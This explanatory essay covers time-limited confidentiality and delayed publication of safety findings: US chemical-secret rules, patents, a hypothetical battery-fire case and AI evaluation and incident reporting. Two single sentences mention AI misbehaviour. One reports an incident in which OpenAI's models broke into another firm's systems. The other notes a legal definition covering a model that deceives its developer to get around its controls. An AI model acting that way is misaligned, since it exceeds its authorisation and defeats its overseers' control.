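# Time-Limited Confidentiality and Delayed Publication of Safety Findings

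## What it means to keep a finding secret for a limited time

Time-limited confidentiality lets the holder of information keep it from the public for a set period, after which the holder must either publish it or justify keeping it secret longer. Several fields already use it. A US manufacturer that gives the government sensitive data about a chemical can keep much of it confidential for ten years, after which it must justify the secrecy again. Patent offices keep an inventor's application confidential for a while and then publish it. Sponsors of clinical trials have deadlines for posting their results, though some may get permission to post late.

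Temporary secrecy is easier to defend when the hidden information is a recipe or a design than when it concerns safety. A company that tests its own product is often the first to learn that the product can hurt people, and until it discloses this, its customers face a risk they don't know about. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are now in this position. They test their models for dangerous abilities, keep records of what has gone wrong, and publish some of this information.

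### The vocabulary

A safety finding is a test result, study or incident record that bears on whether a product or system can harm people. US chemical law has a narrower term, "health and safety study". The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main federal law on industrial chemicals, defines it as any study of any effect of a chemical on health or the environment, including the underlying information, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in *Frequent Questions about TSCA CBI*. Under EPA's rules the chemical's identity counts as part of the study, so a finding can include the information its owner wants to keep secret.

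A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The federal definition in the U.S. Code (2021) covers almost any financial, scientific or technical information that meets those conditions. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the western states, separately requires that the information actually be secret. Neither definition contains a time limit, so a trade secret lasts as long as it stays secret and keeps its value.

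Confidential business information (CBI) is information that a company gives to a US agency and claims is commercially sensitive, and that the agency must not disclose. EPA interprets the term using an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. That exemption covers confidential commercial and financial information as well as trade secrets. A company that claims CBI normally has to substantiate the claim in writing with specific facts. EPA does not accept a bare assertion that the company would lose its competitive advantage if the information were disclosed.

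A sunset is a fixed date on which protection from disclosure ends unless someone renews it. The law firm Steptoe, in *EPA Prepares For TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns And Litigation* (2026), uses the word for confidentiality claims about chemicals that were due to start expiring in June 2026. A deferral is permission for a company to publish after an existing deadline.

A company redacts a document by removing selected passages and publishing the rest, and the removal can be permanent. Under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, for example, a developer that redacts a published document must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. The clause sets no date for making that version public, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

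Publication lag is the time between the day someone makes a finding and the day the public can read it. Two rules with the same confidentiality period can produce very different lags if the periods start on different days.

### Five choices in any rule on delay

A rule on delayed publication has to specify who sees the finding immediately and in how much detail, because a promise of "disclosure" alone leaves both open. Immediate access could go to the public, a regulator, a vetted reviewer (an outside expert who reads confidential material under an agreement to protect it), or nobody outside the company. Different readers can get different levels of detail. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents (systems that carry out tasks through software tools with little supervision), suggests varying the detail according to whether a report is for public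 release, technical reproduction or a court. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes reviewers who work inside a developer's offices with access like an employee's. It lists four options for what the public might get afterwards: nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. It favours a detailed report at least every quarter.

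The rule also needs an event that starts the time limit. Outsiders can date a filing or a product launch more easily than a discovery, but the company controls whether and when it files or launches. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report on a new model when it deploys the model, which means making it available to third parties. A model that it uses only in-house does not require a report. The dates of incidents can also be unclear. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, note that the European Commission's reporting template asks for a start date, an end date and a detection date without formally defining them. The "end" could be the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

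The next choice is how long the secrecy lasts. A fixed number of years is predictable but may be too long or too short for a particular secret. A condition, such as "until the company has repaired the fault", fits better, but somebody has to judge whether the company has met it. Another choice is who can extend the period. If a company can renew its own protection by sending in a form, the secrecy may never end. It is more likely to end if an agency has to read the company's reasons and agree. The last choice is which events force earlier release, such as an injury, a court order, or proof that the secret is already out.

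### One finding under three rules

A hypothetical company sells batteries for electric bicycles. On 1 March 2027, its laboratory finds that the battery catches fire when a charger overcharges it. The test report contains this result, the battery's electrolyte recipe, and the exact charger command that causes the fire.

Under rule A, the company must publish the result within ten days, though it may redact the recipe and the command. Under rule B, it must tell the regulator within ten days and a vetted reviewer within sixty, and the public gets the report a year after the regulator does. Under rule C, the company must file its test results each 31 December for every product then on sale, and may keep them from everyone except the regulator for five years after filing.

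| Rule | Regulator learns | Vetted reviewer learns | Public learns | Publication lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 March 2027 | 11 March 2027 | 11 March 2027 | 10 days |
| B | 11 March 2027 | 30 April 2027 | 11 March 2028 | 376 days |
| C | 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2032 | 31 December 2032 | about 5 years 10 months |

Under Rule C, the regulator is also uninformed for ten months, and during that time nobody outside the company can order a recall.

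Suppose that a battery catches fire in a flat on 10 June 2027 and injures two people. Rule B requires the regulator to publish within ten days of an injury, so the public learns of the finding by 20 June 2027, almost nine months early. Rule C has no such requirement, so its dates do not change. Extensions delay publication. Under rule B, the regulator may grant one extension of six months, to 11 September 2028. Under rule C, the company renews its own claim for five years at a time, so unless somebody checks its reasons, 31 December 2032 is only the earliest possible date.

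Rule C also has a larger gap. If the company withdraws the battery from sale in November 2027, it has nothing to file in December, so the time limit never starts. The people who already own the battery may never hear about the fault.

### Three reasons for delay

The company could give three different reasons for holding the battery report back, and each covers a different part of the document.

Commercial value is a reason to keep the electrolyte recipe secret, because a rival who read it could copy it. This justifies secrecy from competitors for as long as the recipe gives the company an advantage. It offers little ground for hiding the recipe from a regulator that can keep a confidence, and usually none for hiding the fire risk. Bad news costs a company sales because customers learn the truth about the product, without giving any secret to a rival. Charnock, Williams and colleagues draw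 the same line for AI. They want outside reviewers to keep editorial control so that a developer cannot redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

The danger of misuse is a reason to withhold the charger command, since anyone who sent it to a stranger's charger could start a fire. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) named this kind of danger an information hazard, which he defined as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. He separates data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where the general idea is enough to create the risk. Redacting the charger command deals with the data hazard, but a competent attacker might still work the command out from the fact that overcharging makes the battery burn. The danger of misuse justifies secrecy until the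 company has repaired the chargers, and nobody can set that date on 1 March. Bostrom's catalogue also includes the risk that a competitor obtains a firm's intellectual property. SB 53 treats trade secrets and public safety as separate grounds for redaction, and the term "information hazard" is more useful if it keeps that distinction and excludes commercial loss.

A company may need time to check a result before publishing it. One test can be wrong, and the company may reasonably want to repeat it on a second batch before alarming its customers. This can justify withholding the main finding as well as the details, but normally only for weeks, and the company can still warn the regulator early. Sidhu and colleagues describe the Commission's template as allowing for this, with the likely cause given in a first report and the root cause in a final one. Outside reviewers also need time to check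 their work. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, investigated an incident at OpenAI in which the company's models had broken into another firm's systems. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues, the groups planned to spend two days on site but took six, partly to correct limitations in earlier versions of their report.

A company may need time to check a finding, but that cannot justify five years of silence, and protecting a trade secret cannot justify hiding a danger. Companies tend to give these reasons together, which makes them hard to test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' published safety policies, quotes one policy that promises to share evaluation information publicly while taking care "to minimize information hazards" and "to protect commercially sensitive information". The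 paper calls for more detail, set out in advance, on what the developer would redact.

### What AI evaluations and incident reports contain

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The public usually sees a score or a summary of what can be a long record. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how much of that record a developer might show to outside evaluators. At the minimal level, the developer only makes assertions about its internal tests. For instance, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. A middle level adds the method, the sample size and the confidence intervals. The fullest level includes complete internal reports with their thresholds, an analysis of how well the safeguards worked, and transcripts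 of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

More detail makes the result easier to check but also more sensitive. Information about how a developer selects its training data or designs its scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps, could help a competitor. Transcripts may contain information about specific pathogens or reveal weaknesses in the safeguards, which could enable misuse. Some details are sensitive for both reasons. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues suggest redacting sensitive material that is not core to the results, which assumes that the sensitive material can be separated from the core material.

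A regulator can often publish a safety warning without revealing a trade secret. If a battery catches fire, for example, the regulator can publish that fact and keep the recipe secret. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, gives reasons to doubt that this is always possible with AI. A developer might invent a highly efficient testing procedure that a competitor could reconstruct from its basic premise. The developer might then lawfully redact the whole procedure, and readers could not judge whether the test was any good. Hattingh adds that the mere fact that a developer has achieved a particular capability could be a trade secret. Disclosing that a model can do something dangerous may therefore both warn the public and give competitors valuable commercial information.

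Checking an evaluation also takes time. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which accompanies the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most external evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or re-run failed ones. Findings made under those conditions may need rechecking before anyone relies on them.

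An incident report is an account of an event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly did so, or acted outside what its operators had authorised. Sidhu and colleagues compared existing templates and found that all of them cover the timeline, the system involved, the cause and the impact, in varying depth. California requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model, which would be of almost no use to a competitor.

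Explaining why the system failed involves commercially sensitive material. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes that reports include the exact model version and non-sensitive settings, while developers keep records of the architecture, training methods and evaluation results and share them with investigators on request. Separating the material this way may also affect how many incidents are reported, since *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting. The paper's counterexample is European aviation, where the law requires reports and also requires the authorities to remove identifying details.

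A legal reporting deadline applies only to events that meet the law's definition of an incident. The EU AI Act's "serious incident" requires actual harm, while California's "critical safety incident" also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

On whether, and for how long, a company may hold such material back, there are five main positions:

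- Protect first, publish later: the law should guarantee secrecy for a fixed term, then require the owner to publish or to defend the secret afresh.
- Publish safety findings at once: commercial secrecy should never delay information about harm to people.
- Protect secrets for as long as they have value: an expiry date destroys property that may still be worth a great deal.
- Tell regulators now and the public later: officials can act on a finding long before everyone reads it.
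- Withhold dangerous detail until defences exist: the repair, and no calendar date, should decide when the public sees it.

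## Protect first, publish later: patents and the ten-year limit on chemical secrets

The argument for protecting first and publishing later treats secrecy as a loan from the public. The law gives a company that paid to learn something a head start over rivals that did not, for a stated period. The company must then publish the information or persuade an official that it still needs the secret. Supporters think this is fair because everyone knows the terms beforehand. The company can plan around the date, and the public can expect to see the information eventually, which ordinary trade secret law does not guarantee.

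The patent is the model for this position. But inventors apply for patents voluntarily, and a company with an awkward test result would not volunteer it. The closest compulsory version in US regulation is section 14(e) of TSCA, which since 2016 has limited the protection of many chemical secrets to ten years.

### The patent bargain

A patent is a government grant that lets an inventor stop other people from making, using or selling an invention. To get one, the inventor has to explain the invention, and US law requires a written description full and clear enough for a person skilled in the field to make and use it. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the US Supreme Court struck down patent claims to a whole class of cholesterol-lowering antibodies because Amgen had described only 26 of them and left other scientists to find the rest by trial and error.

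The patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after the filing date, whether or not it has decided to grant the patent. A granted patent normally expires 20 years after filing. Some owners get extra time for delays at the patent office or in drug approval. Owners who stop paying renewal fees lose their patents early, but they cannot pay to extend the term. American applications used to stay secret until grant, but Congress changed that for applications filed from November 2000. An inventor who files only in the United States can still ask the office not to publish before grant.

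Suppose the company that makes batteries for electric bicycles files for a patent on its electrolyte recipe on 1 March 2027. The office publishes the application around 1 September 2028, and a patent, if granted, runs until 1 March 2047. For most of the eighteen and a half years between those dates, rivals can read the recipe but may not use it without permission. The company cannot sue until the patent is granted, but US law gives it some protection for the wait after publication. Once it has the patent, it can claim a reasonable royalty for that period from anyone who used the recipe and knew about the application, provided the patent covers substantially the same invention as the published version.

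Defenders of this arrangement describe it as an exchange. In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the Supreme Court treated the years of exclusive use as what the government gives in return for disclosure. The public gets instructions it can build on immediately and use freely once the patent expires. Rivals waste less effort on problems someone else has already solved, and they know roughly when the protection will end. An inventor who dislikes the terms can abandon the application before publication and keep the invention as a trade secret.

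That choice is also the best reason to doubt that the public benefits enough from patents. Inventors have most reason to patent products that rivals could take apart and copy, and most reason to hide factory processes that outsiders will never see. The public may therefore grant exclusive rights in exchange for knowledge it would have gained anyway, and never learn the rest. Defenders can reply that the published description arrives sooner and is easier to follow than a dismantled product, and that the process would have stayed secret without patents too. This reply is weaker for safety findings, because the inventor of a good electrolyte gains from filing a patent, while a company whose battery catches fire gains nothing from announcing it.

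### Ten years for a chemical secret

For TSCA's first forty years, a company that gave EPA information in confidence could expect the agency to keep it secret indefinitely. In November 1994, EPA proposed that confidentiality claims should expire unless companies reasserted them, but industry strongly opposed the idea and EPA never finalised it, according to *TSCA §14-Protection of Confidential Information*, a legal commentary. The commentary also cites a 2010 report by EPA's Inspector General, in which staff estimated that companies requested confidentiality in about 90 per cent of the notices they file before making a new chemical, and in about half of notices of substantial risk, which warn EPA that a chemical may be dangerous. A warning is of little use to the public if the chemical's name is missing, though the estimates do not show how much of each notice companies wanted to withhold.

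Congress imposed the time limit in 2016, in the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act. Under the amended section of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, a company must claim confidentiality when it submits the information. It must state that it has taken reasonable measures to protect the information, that no other federal law requires disclosure, that disclosure would probably substantially harm its competitive position, and that rivals could not readily discover the information by reverse engineering. A company official certifies the statement. For most kinds of information whose protection can expire, the company must also substantiate the claim. EPA must then protect the information for ten years from the date of the claim.

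Several events can end the protection sooner. The company may withdraw its claim, or EPA may learn that the information does not qualify. If EPA bans a chemical or phases it out, the law presumes that protection no longer applies, except for exports and uses the restriction does not cover. The company then has 30 days to ask for continued secrecy or a delay, and EPA must start by presuming that the public interest in disclosure outweighs the company's interest. EPA must also disclose confidential information whenever it decides this is necessary to protect people or the environment from an unreasonable risk, without weighing the cost. It normally gives the company 15 days' notice, but none if the harm is imminent.

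A review can also lengthen the secrecy. EPA must review a confidentiality claim when someone requests the information under the Freedom of Information Act, when it has reason to doubt the claim, or when it finds that the chemical presents an unreasonable risk. If EPA upholds the claim, a new ten-year period begins on the date of that decision. A claim made in 2016 and upheld in 2024 lasts until 2034, unless one of the events above occurs first.

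### What never expires

The ten-year limit does not apply to everything. The U.S. Code lists seven kinds of information that a company need not substantiate and that have no expiry date:

- specific descriptions of manufacturing or processing methods;
- marketing and sales information;
- the names of suppliers and customers;
- the full composition of a mixture and the percentage of each ingredient;
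- the specific use or function of a chemical in a process, mixture or article;
- the production or import volumes of an individual company;
- the identity of a chemical that nobody has yet offered for sale, if the company claimed it as confidential in its first notice.

EPA must protect this information until the company withdraws the claim or the agency becomes aware that the information doesn't qualify. EPA may still publish production volumes as totals or ranges and general descriptions of how industry makes and uses a chemical.

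These exemptions cover much of what a competitor would most want to see. If TSCA applied to the battery company's electrolyte, the recipe would count as the composition of a mixture, and its protection would never expire. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell, in *TSCA CBI Re-substantiation* (2026), lists what remains subject to the ten-year limit: a chemical's identity, structure and formula once it is on the market, the company's name, and anything else outside the seven exempt categories. Secrecy therefore resembles a loan only for those items, since exempt information can stay secret indefinitely. A defender could answer that Congress drew the line sensibly, because doctors and researchers can use a chemical's name to look up its hazards but couldn't use a customer list that way.

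EPA's *CBI Claim Expiration* explains that the ten-year period for keeping a chemical's name confidential starts with the first approved claim that any company made for that chemical after 22 June 2016. Later claims do not reset it. If one company claims the name on 1 September 2016 and another does so on 1 September 2024, both claims expire on 1 September 2026, so the second company gets only two years of confidentiality. EPA says it uses a single date because the law requires it to publish one expiry date for each chemical on the confidential part of the TSCA Inventory, its list of chemicals in US commerce. The rule also stops companies from keeping a name secret by taking turns to claim it.

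The public gets some information about a secret chemical during the ten years. The company must supply a generic name that describes the structure as closely as it can without revealing the confidential features. Once EPA approves the claim, it assigns the chemical an identifier and must attach it to all the non-confidential information it holds on that chemical. Each year it must also publish a list of the identifiers with their expiry dates. When a claim expires, EPA has to link the identifier to the real name as far as practicable, so a researcher who has followed an unnamed chemical for years can connect the earlier documents to the named one. Under a similar rule for AI, a regulator might give an unnamed model an identifier and use it in every published incident report, so that readers could see when several incidents involved the same system.

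### From notice to release

EPA must notify a company at least 60 days before its confidentiality claim expires. It does so by posting lists on its website, and it also tries to message each company through its electronic filing system. To keep the secret, the company must request an extension after EPA gives notice and at least 30 days before the expiry date. EPA has until the expiry date to decide.

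A claim that a company made on 1 September 2016 for something other than a chemical's identity would go through these steps:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2016 | The company submits the information and claims confidentiality |
| 3 July 2026 | Last day for EPA to give notice |
| 2 August 2026 | Last day for the company to request an extension |
| 1 September 2026 | The claim expires, and EPA must by now have granted or refused the request |
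| 1 October 2026 | Earliest release if EPA refuses the request on the expiry date |

The last row follows from a rule that EPA must explain a refusal in writing and then wait 30 days before releasing the information. If the company sues in federal district court during that time, EPA may not release the information until the court rules, with a few exceptions.

If no request arrives, EPA may publish the information without further notice, but it doesn't have to. The expiry ends the agency's duty to protect the information. Section 14(e) sets no deadline for publishing it, whereas a patent office publishes on schedule. Chemical names do have a regular route to publication, because EPA moves a name to the public part of the Inventory after a denied claim and issues a new edition about every six months. Other documents may be harder to find. EPA puts many non-confidential submissions in ChemView,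 its public database, and keeps most of the others at its Washington headquarters for people who ask.

The statute sets "no limit on the number of extensions" a company can receive, so long as EPA finds that each request establishes the need for more time. The name of a chemical from 2016 could stay secret until 2036, then 2046, and so on. The ten-year "sunset" works more like a periodic review than an end date. A patent can't be extended indefinitely. That difference matters when people defend the chemical rule by pointing to patents, because the public is sure to get a patented invention but may never get a chemical secret.

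How much the limit achieves depends on how strictly EPA examines extension requests. According to *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests*, a set of EPA slides from May 2026, the agency will review every request. By comparison, it checks every fourth submission containing new claims for information other than chemical identities. When a company asks to extend a claim for such information, however, it may tick an option that refers EPA to its original substantiation, and the form then gives it no way to update its reasons. A company can thus ask to keep a secret until 2036 based on what it wrote about its competitors in 2016. EPA may still refuse, but it would be judging the secret's current value from ten-year-old evidence.

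Delay at the agency also favours the company, because under the statute a claim survives if EPA fails to decide on a request. EPA's *Expiration and Extension of Confidential Business Information (CBI) Claims* (2026), the formal notice of how the process would work, confirms that the agency will release nothing until it has met the requirements for notice and review. This protects companies from losing a secret through an official's mistake, which seems reasonable in a single case. Across thousands of claims, however, it means that an understaffed agency prolongs secrecy when it fails to act.

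The risk is real at EPA. National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the agency is falling further behind its statutory deadlines while facing possible budget cuts, and that its authority to collect TSCA fees was to end on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. EPA had already extended its deadline for reviewing older confidentiality claims for chemical identities from February 2024 to February 2026, and in 2024 it blamed its computer systems for having sent out final determinations on only 254 chemicals. Patent publication is much less exposed to such delays because the 18 months run out whether or not an examiner has opened the file.

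### The first expiries

The first claims reached their ten-year limit on 22 June 2026. EPA had posted a list of claims due to expire by 31 July, and National Law Review's *Are Your TSCA Confidentiality Claims Expiring Soon?* (2026) counted 293 on it. That number is only a rough guide to how many secrets were about to become public, because EPA was still removing submissions that did not belong on its lists, it listed chemical identities separately, and any company could request an extension.

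The last day for notice on the earliest claims was 23 April, sixty days before 22 June. National Law Review dates the announcement to 23 April, but EPA (2026) dated its release 24 April. The agency had also planned to message companies directly, so the list may not have been their only notice. If it was, and it came a day late, EPA's rule would keep those first claims confidential until the agency corrected the notice.

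More confidentiality claims reach the ten-year limit every month. EPA expected the process to affect several thousand submissions by the end of 2027, according to Steptoe. Claims for many chemical identities reach the limit in 2026, ten years after a round of production reporting, and another large group does so in 2028.

EPA has published little about the outcome. Its expiry page was last updated on 29 May, before the first claims expired, and its review statistics cover first-time claims up to April 2025. Neither shows how many extensions companies requested or how many EPA granted or refused, and neither identifies any information that EPA released. If a company asked to extend one of the first claims and EPA refused on 22 June, the earliest EPA could have released the information was 22 July, or later if the company sued.

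EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* reports 10,693 cases in which the agency made a final determination on first-time confidentiality claims. EPA approved every claim in 6,483 of them (61 per cent), denied every claim in 3,042 (28 per cent), and approved some claims and denied others in 1,168 (11 per cent). Companies withdrew all their claims in another 573 cases. So in nearly two out of five decided cases, a company had claimed more than it could justify to EPA. That is a good argument for some kind of review, though the totals do not separate weak claims from incomplete paperwork.

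The outcome of extension requests is harder to predict from these figures. Companies will probably not renew their weakest claims, which should raise the approval rate. But EPA has never examined many of the claims now expiring, because it reviewed only a quarter of the submissions containing claims for information other than chemical identity.

A renewal requirement could release information even if EPA never refused a request. Preparing a request takes staff time, so companies have a reason to give up secrets that no longer matter, and the agency doesn't have to judge their value. This is probably the strongest practical argument for a time limit with renewals. But it works only if companies let claims lapse on purpose, and some may do so by accident. Steptoe reports industry complaints about unclear notification, difficulty tracking claims, changes of personnel and the general burden.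 EPA warned companies about lapsed accounts and forgotten passphrases, and by 29 May it was telling them that some submissions on its first list might no longer be eligible for extension. A company that loses a valuable secret by accident cannot get it back, because information that has become public no longer qualifies for protection.

### What the public would offer in return

When a confidentiality claim under TSCA expires, the company loses its secrecy and gets nothing in return, whereas an inventor whose patent application is published may still gain exclusive use. If a rival reads the name of the chemical and starts making it, the company can object only if it also holds a patent. Defenders of the rule can still call it fair, because the company had to give EPA the information as a condition of doing business and was allowed to keep it from the public for ten years.

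That defence works for a chemical's name but is much less convincing for a safety finding, because the delay affects different people. If a patent application stays secret for 18 months, a rival may waste money inventing the same thing. If the battery company's test result stays secret for as long, its customers bear the risk without knowing it or being able to opt out. In principle, TSCA does not delay this kind of information, since section 14 largely excludes health and safety studies on marketed chemicals from its protection. The ten-year rule is a precedent for delaying the commercial details that surround a safety finding, but a poor one for delaying the finding itself.

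A patent would not help the battery company either. Nobody can patent the fact that a battery burns. The company might patent a safer charger, but the test result has no commercial use that it could license. Publication would reduce its sales and perhaps expose it to lawsuits, and a right to exclude rivals from using the result would prevent neither.

The patent analogy is stronger when applied to the cost of testing. The company paid for the overcharging test, and if it has to publish, a rival with a similar battery learns of the danger for free. A company that expects this may decide to let someone else test first. Patents address the same problem for inventions, and at least two US laws reward safety testing in a similar way without letting the results stay secret permanently. Pesticide law opens most safety data to the public but restricts how rivals can use them. For ten years after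 the government first registers a new active ingredient, other companies cannot rely on the original data to register their own products without permission, and for fifteen years after the data are submitted they must at least offer to pay. Drug law adds six months to a company's existing market protection if it carries out studies in children that the Food and Drug Administration has requested.

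Both of these also depend on the rival needing government approval. The regulator can refuse to count the first company's data in the rival's application, or make the rival wait. An AI developer in California needs no such approval to release a model, so a regulator there can't protect it from competitors in this way. SB 53 offers developers no exclusive rights in exchange for the reports they must publish.

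Exclusive rights over the test method would be a worse idea. A patent might suit Hattingh's example of an AI developer with a highly efficient testing procedure, if a court did not dismiss the procedure as an abstract idea. The developer could publish the method safely, and outsiders could judge whether it was any good. But other developers would need a licence to use it until the patent expired, while a legislature that cares about safety would want them all to start using it immediately.

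The public could instead offer legal leniency. A regulator might reduce the fine for a company that reported a fault promptly and published it on time, which would encourage candour at little cost to the public. If the law also barred injured customers from using the report in court, the burden of encouraging that candour would fall on the people the battery burned.

Governments could also require publication without offering anything in return. They offer patents in exchange for disclosure because inventors can otherwise keep their work secret, and a legal duty to publish removes that option. But a company can still choose not to run a test, and then it has nothing to publish, whatever the deadline. TSCA addresses this by letting EPA order companies to test their chemicals, but according to National Law Review's mid-year update, the agency had not issued such an order since October 2024.

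## Publish safety findings at once

Supporters of immediate publication object when a company waits to tell people that its product can injure them. They accept that the company may keep its electrolyte recipe secret for ten years or longer. They would also allow it a few days to rule out a laboratory error before publishing a safety finding, but no delay to protect sales or a lead over rivals.

### Who bears the risk during a delay

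While the e-bike battery company withholds its test result, it keeps selling the batteries at full price and customers keep charging them at home. Those customers accepted the ordinary risks of owning a battery, but nobody asked whether they would accept the risk the test found. Because they don't know about it, they have no reason to unplug the charger.

The harm grows with the delay. Suppose 40,000 of the batteries are in use and the fault sets fire to one in 20,000 each month, or two a month. Under rule A the public learns of the fault on 11 March 2027, and under rule B a year later. If every owner would have stopped using the battery after a warning, the extra year causes about 24 fires. Some owners would ignore a warning, so the real number would be lower.

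Unlike a lost sale, a burn can't be undone with money. The company may later apologise and pay damages, but only to people who can prove that the battery caused the fire, which is hard while the company has the only test report.

The company also decides how long to wait, and it gains from waiting. Even an honest manager is likely to want another test after a bad result but not after a good one. Supporters therefore prefer a flat ban on commercial delay to weighing the company's interests against its customers' in each case.

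Some writers apply the same argument to AI capabilities that have not yet hurt anyone. *We need to know what's happening with AI*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, calls on developers to disclose breakthrough capabilities as soon as they discover them. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told the newsletter that the public deserves "disclosure closer in time to when the capabilities are noticed" so that people have more time to prepare. For a model that can explain new routes to biological weapons, though, the article asks only that biosecurity experts and government officials be told immediately.

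### The chemical studies that companies can't keep confidential

US chemical law already largely reflects this view. Section 14(b) of TSCA removes confidentiality from any health and safety study that a company submits on a chemical already on sale, or on one that needs testing or a notice to EPA before manufacture. It also removes confidentiality from information that EPA takes from such a study. The company's commercial interest doesn't affect this, and the ten-year limit doesn't apply. If someone requests the study under the Freedom of Information Act, EPA cannot refuse on the ground that it is commercially sensitive.

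The exceptions protect manufacturing know-how. EPA may not release information from a study, including a formula or molecular structure, if it would disclose how a company makes or processes the chemical or the proportions of the ingredients in a mixture. Confidential material stays protected even when it is in the same document as material that EPA can release. If TSCA applied to the battery report, the public could read that the battery burns but not how much of each solvent the electrolyte contains.

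Deciding how much of a report counts as the study is harder. EPA's rule excludes the name of the company that submitted the report, the company's marketing plans and costs, and the name of any laboratory that the company owns or is closely affiliated with. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, argued that the study was the entire document. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that argument in *Environmental Defense Fund v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) because the excluded matters do not bear on a chemical's effects. That reasoning is convincing for the costs but less so for the laboratory's name, since readers would probably examine a result more carefully if they knew that the manufacturer had tested its own product.

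Disclosure of the chemical's name is more disputed. EPA's rules treat the name as part of the study, but Duvall (2018), an industry lawyer, argues that Congress opened only information about effects and left trade secrets inside the studies protected. The environmental law organisation Earthjustice (2012) had already attacked a similar argument from the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, accusing it of ignoring the plain words of the law and inventing a test that weighs competing interests. The law's wording seems to favour Earthjustice, because the exception protects a molecular structure only if it discloses a process. A warning without the chemical's name is also of little practical use.

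Section 14(b) of TSCA doesn't set a date for publication. The D.C. Circuit held that TSCA allows EPA to publish all non-confidential information but does not generally require it to. For new chemicals, however, EPA must announce a company's notice within five business days, with the chemical's uses and the results of certain tests, and must make the non-confidential parts of the notice available to anyone interested.

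A doctor or nurse treating someone exposed to a chemical can also get confidential information about it by explaining the need in writing and agreeing to keep the information confidential. In an emergency, firefighters, police officers and poison-centre staff can get it too, and they can complete the paperwork afterwards. This helps people who are already ill, but only if the person treating them suspects the chemical.

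### Environmental Defense Fund v. Zeldin

In March 2020, EDF and four other environmental organisations sued EPA for failing to publish what TSCA requires about new chemicals. The case is now called *Environmental Defense Fund v. Zeldin*. An earlier opinion in the case, *Environmental Defense Fund v. Regan* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, describes claims about roughly 247 premanufacture notices, which companies file before making a new chemical. EPA received one notice on 7 February 2014 and announced it 211 days after the deadline. The groups allege that EPA announced at least 35 notices only after it had approved the chemicals.

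They also say EPA withheld safety information. One notice covered an isocyanate, a type of chemical that can be dangerous to workers. According to the groups, the worker exposure document in the file EPA supplied was entirely blank, and EPA approved the chemical without restrictions a few months later. These are allegations, but Bloomberg Law's *Chemical Safety Details Withheld From Public, EPA Concedes* (2020) reports that the agency acknowledged full or partial redactions of safety data in some notices.

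In August 2024, the court refused to end the case and ordered EPA to produce its full record. The law firm Wiley's *US District Court in DC Breaks New Ground for TSCA Transparency* highlights the court's opinion that EPA's duty to make the notices available is "freestanding", so it doesn't depend on any decision EPA is making about the chemical. Otherwise, EPA could escape the duty by approving a chemical before publishing the file. The court also held that companies could still claim confidentiality under section 14.

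In December 2025, the court ordered EPA to give the groups 84 unredacted notices, but the public can't read them. Keller and Heckman's *CBI in the Crosshairs* (2026), a law firm's presentation, lists the conditions: the groups and their outside lawyers must keep the material strictly confidential, any discussion of it takes place in closed hearings, and the lawyers must return or destroy the documents within 90 days of the end of the case.

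Industry lawyers objected strongly in a commentary that ACOEL, the American College of Environmental Lawyers, published in April 2026 and Mondaq reprinted. They argue that the order covers far more than the groups' claims require, and they describe the notices as blueprints for new chemicals. They also complain that EPA and the groups negotiated the conditions without the companies, and that the order gives a company no adequate remedy if someone accidentally leaks its information. EPA began notifying the companies on 23 January 2026, and each had 30 days to go to court.

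The complaint about the negotiations seems fair, because the companies had the most to lose. The complaint about the order's scope is weaker. If EPA had sent only the pages about health, it would have decided again which pages those were, and the groups are suing because they distrust that decision. Bloomberg Law's *Court Delays Release of Chemical Information from Arkema, Others* (2026) reports that the court moved EPA's deadline from 23 March to 22 May so that the parties could address the concerns of one manufacturer, Arkema. By then, the groups had spent more than six years trying to see files that they say the law entitled them to at the start.

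### Rofecoxib: three years of avoidable risk

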